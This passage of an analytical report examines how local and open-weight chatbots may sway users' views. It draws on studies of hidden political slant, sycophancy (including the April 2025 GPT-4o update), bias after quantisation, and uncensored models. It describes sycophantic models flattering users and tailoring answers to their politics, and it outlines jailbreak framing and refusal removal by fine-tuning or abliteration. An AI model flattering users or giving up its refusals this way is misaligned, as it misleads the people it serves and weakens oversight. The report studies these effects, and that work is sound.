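Velez and colleagues studied one issue, basic income, and changed only the system prompt. A political slant in a model's weights could behave differently, because it might affect answers about taxes, housing, schools and policing whenever the user raised any of them. They say that post-training for persuasion, or biased web sources, might have had a stronger effect. But they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so they would expect a hidden slant to have even less effect on an issue where people have already taken sides. They also point out that a broad slant would give outsiders more chances to detect it.

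Most of the evidence concerns politics, although most conversations are about other things. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also mentions an experiment in which people were much less willing to take moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So users do weigh what they read, but someone who asks whether to leave a job has usually not made up their mind and may have nobody arguing the other side.

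### When the user asks for help with a decision

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had around 300 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, each use a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or an instruction to be neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, received the chatbot's comments, discussed them, and submitted a final version.

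Participants shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's political side, even when it opposed their own. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut the share for schools by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for schools by 5.0. Almost half of the participants in this task asked the chatbot what it thought of their allocation.

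In the other task, people gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The slanted chatbots usually shifted opinion here too. But on a conservative proposal, Republicans who used the conservative chatbot hardly differed from those who used the neutral one, probably because they already supported it. On the liberal proposals, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues suspect that people lacked fixed party positions on such unfamiliar subjects. A mild lean in the supposedly neutral model could also have contributed, but the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

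These effects look much larger than those of Velez's hidden arguments, but the two studies are compatible. Fisher's participants had to discuss the subject, had little reason to care about their first answer, and gave their final answer minutes later. Velez's participants were planning trips or writing emails, and the model mentioned basic income only in passing. A user with a slanted local model is probably in each of these situations at different times. The model has little effect on their politics while they write code, but possibly a large one when they ask which school board candidate has the better plan.

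About two-thirds of participants given a slanted chatbot correctly said it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no significant sign that these people resisted its influence better than those who didn't notice. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons. The study was too small to measure either difference well.

### Whether people trust their own machine too much

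A person who installs a local model to escape a company's influence may become less wary of the answers they get. If suspicion of the company had made them more careful, the same slanted answer could influence them more when it comes from the local model than when it came from the company's online one.

A model can be less persuasive when users suspect it of political bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held views that most economists reject, for example that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of these views in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,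 with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter warning and by 0.86 after the strong one, which is 28% less than without a warning. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strong one. People who got the strong warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have engaged with the arguments and resisted them rather than stopped reading.

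The chatbot was trying to correct mistakes, so being on guard did not help users here, but the warning would presumably have worked the same way against a bad argument. Both warnings were specific, and both reduced persuasion more than a general note that AI models have biases which their makers try to correct. A local user who knows only in general terms that every model has some bias may therefore get little protection from that knowledge.

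This result seems to conflict with Fisher's, where spotting the bias made no clear difference. Timing may explain this, since DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people before the conversation, while Fisher and colleagues asked participants about bias after the chatbot had made its case. Another possible explanation is that DiGiuseppe and Robison chose at random who received a warning. The people who noticed the slant in Fisher's study may have differed from the rest in other ways, perhaps because they saw a more blatant version of it.

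The warning experiment gives a rough idea of how much a false sense of safety could matter. A man might avoid ChatGPT because he thinks its maker supports the other party, then install a local model that he thinks of as his own. If the switch removed as much suspicion as the strong warning created, the average shift would rise from 0.86 to 1.20, an increase of 40%. That estimate is probably too high for most people, because most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias and so had little suspicion to lose.

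Repeated use may build trust in a chatbot wherever the model runs. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions had access to earlier sessions or to the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and one version had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, and much less because of the information it had about them. Users could presumably become familiar with a local model in the same way, even with its memory switched off.

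It is less clear that familiarity makes people easier to persuade. In Velez's experiment, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the slant began. The hidden arguments later had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who trusted the service and 0.021 on those who didn't, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance.

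No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a local or a hosted model and compared how much each changed their views. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Everyone could use the same weights and system prompt, and the researchers would tell half of them, truthfully, that the model was running on their own computer. Any difference in persuasion would then come from people's beliefs about where the model was running.

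The nearest evidence is *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 422 people, including 138 who used only hosted chatbots and 122 who also ran a local one. Those who also ran a local chatbot were, if anything, less guarded with hosted ones. Forty per cent of them used hosted chatbots for emotional support, compared with 12% of those who used only hosted chatbots, and 20% had never told a hosted chatbot anything about their mental health, compared with 54%. The two groups were about equally worried about companies having their data.

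These answers describe how people behave with hosted services, so they don't show whether the same people trust a local model more. They do suggest that not everyone who runs a model at home is wary. Zufferey and colleagues suspect that many of the respondents are enthusiasts who want to try everything. Some may not run a local model at all. In the first round of screening, 36% of people who used hosted chatbots said they also had a local one, which is high enough to suggest that some misunderstood the question.

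## Whether a fixed copy stops values from shifting

Keeping a fixed copy of a model prevents the values it expresses from shifting, because no provider can change the copy, but it may do little to stop the user's own values from changing.

### The GPT-4o update and retirement

The April 2025 update that OpenAI had to withdraw made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with or flatter users instead of giving its best answer. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

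The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer ranks higher if only the main signal counts, but if the two count equally, the flattering answer averages 0.8 and the honest one 0.7.

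OpenAI's checks missed the change. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Such updates can also change how persuasive a model is, as the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o suggests.

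Because OpenAI controls its model centrally, this fault spread within two days through a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. Central control also let OpenAI remove the fault in less than a week. Someone running another model at home would have noticed nothing. But if a downloaded model had contained the same fault, each owner would have had to hear about it and replace the file. OpenAI's stopgap was a new system prompt, which local users can also write, but only those who notice a problem will do so.

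A provider can also withdraw a model that people want to keep. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and it restored the model for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. OpenAI pointed them to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose personalities it had shaped partly in response to their feedback. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

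GPT-4o's retirement changed the values these users encountered as well as the style. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the newer model had extra guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI saw these changes as protection, but some users found them cold. A few tried to build their own version at home, using the original to train it. No company could retire such a copy, but it might keep any excessive agreeableness it had learned.

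### How quantisation changes bias

Home users can change the weights they run by downloading a different quantised version of the same model, perhaps after buying a computer with more memory. Ferrara (2026) points out in *QuantiBias* that developers test the full-precision model before release, so people often run a version the developers did not test.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models small enough for a laptop on 12,148 questions that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. For example, a question might mention a rich man and a poor man near a shop and ask which of them stole something. Nothing in the text identifies the thief, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. They asked each question five times at each level of precision. The table covers the questions that the full-precision model never answered with a stereotype, and shows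 how many of them got at least one stereotyped answer after quantisation.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Any random disturbance would produce some of this, since a question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only change for the worse. Questions that had always drawn a stereotype improved somewhat, but the overall rate of stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits.

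A model's ability to predict ordinary text, a common measure of general quality, was a poor guide to its new biases. At 4 bits, this ability worsened by 2.8% for Mistral and 10.5% for Phi, yet Mistral developed more new biases.

In a larger study, the changes mostly did cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of up to 14 billion weights with 50 quantised versions. In one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average score did not change significantly. If ten answers in a hundred become biased and ten others stop being biased, the average stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Switches were most common where the original model had been uncertain. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

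Hua and colleagues found that 8-bit versions changed average bias scores significantly in about 2% of comparisons, while 4-bit methods did so in 9% to 13%. The effect also depends on the model. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* that one 3-bit method raised the stereotype score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 3.8 to 13.0 but left a 14-billion-weight Qwen model at 2.2. They also found that quantisation can make a model less toxic.

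Multiple-choice tests don't measure how a model handles a stereotype in ordinary writing. Ferrara asked models to continue articles that opened with a prejudiced claim, for example that the followers of a certain religion are bad parents. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the claim in 85.6% of its answers. Versions of this model and Gemma-4-31B that stored at least 4.0 bits per weight stayed within 5 percentage points of the originals. At 2.8 bits and below, the rate fell by 25 to 54 percentage points. Some of these versions often repeated the opening instead of continuing it. Gemma at 2.2 bits did continue the articles, but it supported the prejudice more often than the original did, by 17 points according to one AI judge and 5 according to the other.

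These results suggest that a 4-bit version of a fairly large model is a reasonable choice, at least for avoiding stereotypes. Someone with a 16GB laptop might want to go lower, because at 2.8 bits the 27-billion-weight Qwen takes up about 9GB instead of 54GB. File names don't reliably show how many bits each weight uses, since the versions labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the point at which behaviour deteriorates is unknown.

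Ko's Taiwan experiment used models compressed to about two bits per weight, so less compressed copies might score differently. The quantisation studies mostly measured stereotypes and the treatment of social groups, so they provide little evidence about political lean.

### Settings, prompts and long conversations

The same file can also behave differently when its owner changes a setting. Turning on written reasoning reduced Qwen3.6-27B's support for stereotypes by 9.5 to 15.1 points when Ferrara asked for advice, stories and social media posts. It made almost no difference to Gemma. Compressing Qwen to about four bits had a much smaller effect than turning on its reasoning.

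Updating the engine that runs the model seems to matter less. Ferrara ran a few tests on a different version of llama.cpp from the rest. Repeating them on the version used for the other tests left all but one borderline estimate within its margin of error.

A new chat template can cause larger problems, such as the stray symbols that reached Fafuła's edited Gemma model. Hua and colleagues cite research in which users obtained unsafe text by departing from a model's usual template, though another study they cite found similar bias scores with and without the template. The system prompt can matter even more, as Ko's four sentences about Taiwan showed. An application update that replaces the default prompt could shift a model's answers without changing its weights.

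Long conversations also change a model's behaviour, because the user's earlier opinions and complaints become part of what it responds to. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, studied this effect in people who had used a chatbot for everyday tasks. Participants reported how closely its political explanations matched their own views. Saved memory may have a similar effect. OpenAI saw cases where memory worsened the effects of sycophancy, but had no evidence that it generally did. A local user can undo this kind of change by starting a new conversation with memory switched off. Replacing the model changes everything at once, so people who frequently switch models lose much of the stability of a fixed copy.

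### A model that takes its user's side

Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreeing with someone is often right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) instead has people rate a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots designed to be sycophantic differed greatly from the others on agreement and obsequiousness, but much less on excitement, so an enthusiastic tone alone is weak evidence of sycophancy.

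For political questions, researchers can change what a model is told about the user and check whether its answer changes. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 13 models, most of them open-weight. Each model commented on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. The prompts included a description of the user's political group, an opinion, both or neither. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

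The researchers measured how easily each type of information moved a model:

susceptibility = average shift with right-leaning information − average shift with left-leaning information

Kimi K2.5 scored 15.8 when it received only the user's political group and −5.2 when it received only the user's opinion. The negative score means that its answers moved away from the user's view. Llama 3.3 70B responded more to opinion (10.3) than to group (4.6). Across the 13 models, those that responded most to a user's group tended to respond least to a stated opinion. A test that gave models only users' opinions would therefore make Kimi look independent, although its answers change a great deal with the user's political group.

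The user may not realise that the model is adapting to a group label. When Fu and colleagues told Kimi that a user belonged to a group called Committed Conservatives, and the user then gave a left-leaning opinion, the model's answer still moved 6.9 points to the right. The answers also became less balanced. The model left out one side's facts in 9% of answers when it had no information about the user, 20% when it had only the user's group, and 28% when it had only the user's opinion.

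Giving a model a political character in its system prompt changed its initial answers but hardly changed how far a user could move them. Among the five models tested this way, the character explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of these shifts. So if a local user writes a prompt to correct a model's political lean, its answers may still shift towards the user's views. An instruction not to flatter the user might work better, since OpenAI's emergency prompt substantially reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the experiment tested only political characters.

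A user can also reveal their politics through word choice. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a test called POLI-SHIFT from pairs of questions that differed only in politically charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The questions covered ten political subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The seven open-weight models changed sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for three closed models.

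| Type of answer | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |

This doesn't establish that open-weight models are generally easier to sway. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, changed sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while the other two closed models did so in less than 1%. The free-text figure for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which AI judge scored the answers.

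Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave models short biographies of the user. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale for the open-weight models, and by 0.61 and 0.68 points for the two closed models that answered often enough to include. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. This finding is compatible with the large effects of group labels in Fu's study, because those labels described political groups.

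Qwen 3.6 27B, which a well-equipped home computer can run, had the largest gap. If a married couple who disagree about immigration share one copy of it, each may conclude that its answers support their own view, and neither would see the other's answers.

### What agreement does to people over time

A model that agrees with everyone can make a reasonable person too confident. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that her manager is treating her unfairly. She expects a chatbot to agree with her 90% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong. When it agrees, she should become 82% sure:

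(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

If she asks again the next day and counts the chatbot's agreement as fresh evidence, she becomes 93% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, its answers aren't evidence and she should still be 60% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studies this problem with a task in which people try to discover a hidden rule and a chatbot confirms or contradicts their guesses.

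Short experiments suggest that a model's agreement hardens political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports both effects in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated, and tended not to recognise the sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and repair the relationship.

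*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest long-term evidence. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with a chatbot discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers with it every other day. The chatbots had the same tone instructions and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

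People who used the sycophantic version did not become significantly more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, but they were more certain than those who used the challenging one. The sycophantic version also had no clear effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. This is some evidence that views do not steadily harden, but the conversations were about personal problems and the study lasted only three weeks. No long-term study appears to have followed people's political views while they used a sycophantic model. Velez's eight-week experiment instead tested a chatbot that argued against its users.

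People's views of their relationships did change. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. These effects are small, but they concern what people want from each other, so they are closer to a change in values than a shift of opinion on one policy would be.

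People also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions, so a fixed model run at home could have the same effect.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, who were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Someone who tries several local models and keeps the most pleasant one may therefore end up with the most sycophantic, and no provider will later withdraw it.

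## How people choose and replace local models

The control view works best if people who run local models use their freedom to avoid slanted ones. But the users researchers have studied mostly seem to care about other things, such as privacy, running costs, having a model that keeps working the same way, and sometimes having one that won't refuse requests.

### What local users say they want

The most detailed evidence comes from the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. For *Open AI in the Wild*, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics. The researchers picked the 23 that fitted their questions and concentrated on the most discussed threads. One researcher then labelled each passage in 134 posts and 2,270 comments with the ideas it contained.

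The table gives the number of labels for the themes most relevant to choosing a model.

| Theme | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building and experimenting | 284 | A program that sorts news by its owner's interests |
| Cost | 144 | Using a computer the member already owns |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping patients' data away from outside companies |
| Role-play | 42 | Writing interactive erotic stories |
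| Censorship | 34 | Wanting a model that allows sexual content |
| Independence | 28 | Owning a model permanently |
| Reliability and transparency | 28 | Avoiding updates that break working prompts |
| Offline use | 18 | Getting programming answers without a connection |

These figures count mentions, not people, and some mentions are arguments against running a model at home. On cost, one member had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted provider, but another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run a small model non-stop for six years before it cost less than using OpenAI's.

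The complaints about reliability come closest to a worry about value drift. An early ChatGPT user wrote that updates "broke my workflows countless times". The user was annoyed that prompts had stopped working, not that the model's values had changed, but keeping a fixed copy of the model prevents both problems.

Installation put some members off. One asked why running a model had to be harder than running Firefox. Others found open models weak in their own language. A Finnish speaker knew of only one that was good at Finnish, and it had more than 300 billion weights. Someone in that position can hardly switch to a less slanted model, although the choice may have improved since.

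People who run local models may still use hosted ones. One member used local models for anything sensitive and ChatGPT for quick answers to unimportant questions. If this is common, local models handle a large share of the personal questions, where a slanted or flattering answer could do the most harm.

### Whether bias affects the choice

Neither bias nor persuasion is among the study's themes or subthemes for adopting open models, but a few of the quoted comments touch on them. One member objected that people who pay for OpenAI's service don't know what biases its model has, and another warned that role-play could "warp your view of people".

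The researchers were studying openness and adoption, so they might have found more concerns about bias if they had looked for them. Reddit also overrepresents young men, and the data end in January 2025, before uncensored models became as easy to make as they are now.

Discussions on Hugging Face show a similar pattern. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 662 threads about 38 popular models by subject. It applied labels for access and licensing 137 times and labels for getting a model to run 121 times. Only two threads raised bias or fairness, and two more were about content moderation.

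This probably understates people's interest in bias. People use the discussion pages largely to get help, and about half the threads concerned models that handle images or other media. The researchers also left out models whose discussions were mostly non-technical or political, including R1 1776, Perplexity's "de-programmed" version of DeepSeek-R1. So at least some users do argue about political slant when a model is known for it.

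Someone who wanted to compare models for bias would find little documentation. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) cites a study by Pepe and others in which only 18% of models on Hugging Face had documentation of their potential biases.

Users can sort Hugging Face's listings by downloads or likes, so models that are already popular are easier to find. To study what else goes with popularity, Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Learning From the Best*, 2026) trained a program to separate the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models from the bottom 80%, using 31 features of each model's page and files. Given one model from each group, the program would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples, and more links to papers and software.

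These features may not cause popularity, since developers have more reason to write a good description for a model that many people already use. None of the 31 features recorded how a model handles contested subjects, so the study can't show whether users favor even-handed models. The features still predicted popularity fairly well without any information about a model's slant.

### Why people remove refusals

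Before uncensored models were common, people who wanted a forbidden answer mostly relied on jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals, such as by presenting the request as a scene in a play. This takes some skill, and providers can block a trick once they learn of it. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that an uncensored model needs no tricks, because someone has already changed the weights and anyone can download the result.

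Changing a model's weights has also become easy. Sokhansanj describes earlier research in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 examples, using a consumer graphics card for about an hour, and the model then complied with nearly every unsafe request it had refused before. According to the NPR report published by WYSU, a user can run Weidmann's program Heretic with two typed commands, and it sometimes finishes in a few minutes.

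Many of the reasons r/LocalLLaMA members give for their choice of model are unrelated to crime. Some write horror stories and need a model that will describe a murder. Others use models for erotic role-play, which they defend as an outlet and as safer than conventional pornography. One woman preferred it because she found pornography too focused on men, with too little emotion and positions that looked painful for the women.

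Some forum members disagreed. A long-time role-player said that knowing the model never understands or cares about anything "breaks the magic". The member who worried about a warped view of people also thought role-play was a poor substitute for socialising.

Some members believed removing refusals makes a model better in general. One argued that a model trained to avoid sexual content is worse at reasoning about ordinary human behaviour, such as flirting and dating. Another thought uncensored models more accurately reflect how people think, including the unpleasant parts. The second claim is doubtful, because Ko's tests on Taiwan showed that removing refusals can leave most of a model's slant in place.

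Many members also object on principle to companies deciding what adults may read or write. Weidmann makes a related argument in the NPR report, comparing AI to a search engine and describing criminal use as a consequence of models being tools. The comparison works better for misuse than for persuasion, because a search engine mainly returns pages by many writers, while a chatbot writes a single answer and can argue with a user who disagrees.

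*Open AI in the Wild* reports that members saw little risk in misuse. They argued that bad actors will always exist, whether or not models are available. They also expected people to get open models from less secure places, such as "a random torrent", if trusted sites stopped hosting them.

The study's own counts are more mixed, with 14 labels for comments that saw a high risk from AI and 14 for comments that saw a low risk. In the quoted example of high perceived risk, a member described the "long-term relationships" with chatbots that companies sell as isolating. This resembles the worry about influence in the lost-safeguards view, but the member blamed companies rather than the lack of supervision at home.

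### How common uncensored models are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "roleplay" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, which are pages that each hold one or more versions of a model. Some may contain role-play models that nobody altered to remove refusals.

Sokhansanj tested the effect of the modifications by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and criminal instructions. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%.

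One unmodified model, the 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. Sokhansanj chose one modified model from each model family, favouring large and recent versions, rather than sampling at random, so the typical modified download may be more or less compliant than 80%.

Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content. People who make these versions may care less about removing those refusals. The test measured whether a model does what a user asks, not how it might affect the user's opinions.

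Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in spring 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report. The whole library also grew, from 1.12 million models up to December 2024, as counted by Choksi and colleagues, to 2.67 million in February 2026, as counted by Wu and colleagues. Using those totals, abliterated models went from about one in 1,900 to one in 450, so their share grew about fourfold while their number grew about tenfold. These counts reflect how easy the models are to make more than how many people use them.

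Downloads are a better sign of demand. The repositories Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, though about a tenth of the repositories had no download figures. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. By this measure, uncensored models are a small part of what people download.

Download counts still don't show how many people use a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face's internal records. According to a revised version of the paper, these records count at most one download per person, per model, per day. Someone who tries twelve models in a weekend and keeps one therefore adds twelve downloads, and a company that fetches the same model onto a new server every morning adds 365 in a year. Copying a model from a friend on a USB stick isn't counted at all.

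Automatic downloads distort the figures further. One popular program for running models downloaded the same small model whenever its developers tested their code, although hardly anyone used that model. The public counts available to Sokhansanj are less precise than the internal counts.

Download counts can also understate how many people use a model, because a hosting company can download it once and then serve it to thousands of people. This probably matters less for uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models. Most people who want an uncensored model therefore have to run it themselves or rent a server to run it on.

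Data on which models people keep installed would come closer to measuring use. The exposed home servers that Ibrahim and colleagues counted could provide some of this data, but people who leave a server open may not be typical of local model users.

### How quickly people move on

People who follow local models seem to move quickly from one to the next. Choksi and colleagues examined 317,669 comments and proposed changes on Hugging Face and found that activity around a model lasted 43 days on average. Comments usually peaked soon after release and then fell sharply. Activity tended to decline more steeply for models whose discussions involved more people.

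The researchers call these communities "nomadic" because their activity moves from one model to the next. The pattern is clearest among models adapted to Apple computers, where activity "herds around each new release". The researchers found similar patterns for models tagged for role-play and for adult content, so people who use models for companionship or fiction may switch just as readily.

Someone who replaced their model every 43 days would use eight or nine a year. Most people probably switch less often. Many of the comments come from people who can't get a new model to run, and they have no reason to keep posting once it works. Someone could use the same model happily for two years and never comment.

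People who often switch local models may still want a model that stays the same, if they only dislike changes they didn't choose. Someone who was furious about a ChatGPT update might install a new local model the same week, because they still have the old file and can go back to it if the new one disappoints. But the answers they get may change more over a year than they would have with a hosted model.

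Switching could also partly make up for the lack of recalls. Enthusiasts who change models within weeks would stop using a faulty one fairly soon, even if they never heard about the fault, but people who install one model and never replace it would keep using it.

### Who supplies the files

A few organisations and individuals supply a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old at the time, which excludes many automatic downloads of older models. The table shows some of the largest suppliers from August 2024 to August 2025.

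| Account | What it mainly supplies | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | Other developers' models, repackaged | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | DeepSeek's own models | 9.6% |
| comfy | Other developers' models, repackaged | 5.4% |
| Qwen | Alibaba's own models | 4.6% |
| mlx-community | Other developers' models, repackaged for Apple computers | 2.6% |

Chinese developers had 17.1% of these downloads and American developers had 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. These figures are more than a year old and cover every kind of model, including image generators and speech recognition. Text generation makes up only about a fifth of downloads.

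A person who believes they are running Google's model may be running a version that someone else has repackaged. Repackagers usually quantise a model or convert it to another format, without trying to change the opinions it expresses. But they decide how heavily to compress it, and their files may include a chat template. Both the compression and the template can change a model's answers, as the experiments on quantisation and templates showed.

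Downloads of uncensored models are concentrated in even fewer accounts. Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts offering these models, but one account had 21.5% of the downloads, the top five had 60.6%, and the top twenty had 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the detailed results attribute it to the top five.) Most of the large accounts seem to belong to individuals or small groups, and users often can't find out who they are.

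Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's share:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

With four equal suppliers, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one supplier has 70% and three have 10% each, it rises to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Longpre and colleagues found that the index for models, developers and countries fell during the early 2020s, as hobbyists and online groups gained download share from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then began to rise again in 2025.

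### Whether choice spreads or narrows a user's exposure

Having many models to choose from could expose people to a wider range of biases, so that no single company's slant dominates. But people could also end up using the same few models, or choose whichever model agrees with them.

Switching models reduces a user's exposure to bias only to the extent that the models' biases differ. Suppose someone uses three models equally over a year, and they lean 3, 2 and 1 points to the left. The average lean is 2 points to the left, which is less than that of the most biased model but still to the left because all three lean that way. If the third model had leaned 2 points to the right instead, the average would have been (3 + 2 − 2) / 3 = 1 point to the left.

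On general politics, the first case is probably more realistic, since most of the models Peng and colleagues tested leaned the same way. On Chinese politics, models differ so much that trying a second one could easily reveal what the first had left out. But a user would have to ask both models the same question, and people who replace a model because it is slow or bad at coding have no particular reason to do that.

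Many models with different names also share an origin. About half of the uncensored repositories Sokhansanj found contained versions of Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 16.6% of those released before March 2025 and 32.1% of those released afterwards. Someone who tries five uncensored versions of Qwen may therefore find much the same slant in all of them. But origin is only a rough guide to a model's slant, since DeepSeek's small distilled models lost nearly all of R1's censorship.

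Herding also narrows exposure, because thousands of enthusiasts who change models in the same week may all switch to the same new release.

There is less evidence that people deliberately choose models that share their politics. The 13 labels under the "politics" theme in the r/LocalLLaMA study concern the role of democracy in developing AI, not the views that models express. People may end up with an agreeable model without meaning to, as most did in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of unlabelled chatbots. Nobody has run the same test with people choosing between downloaded models.

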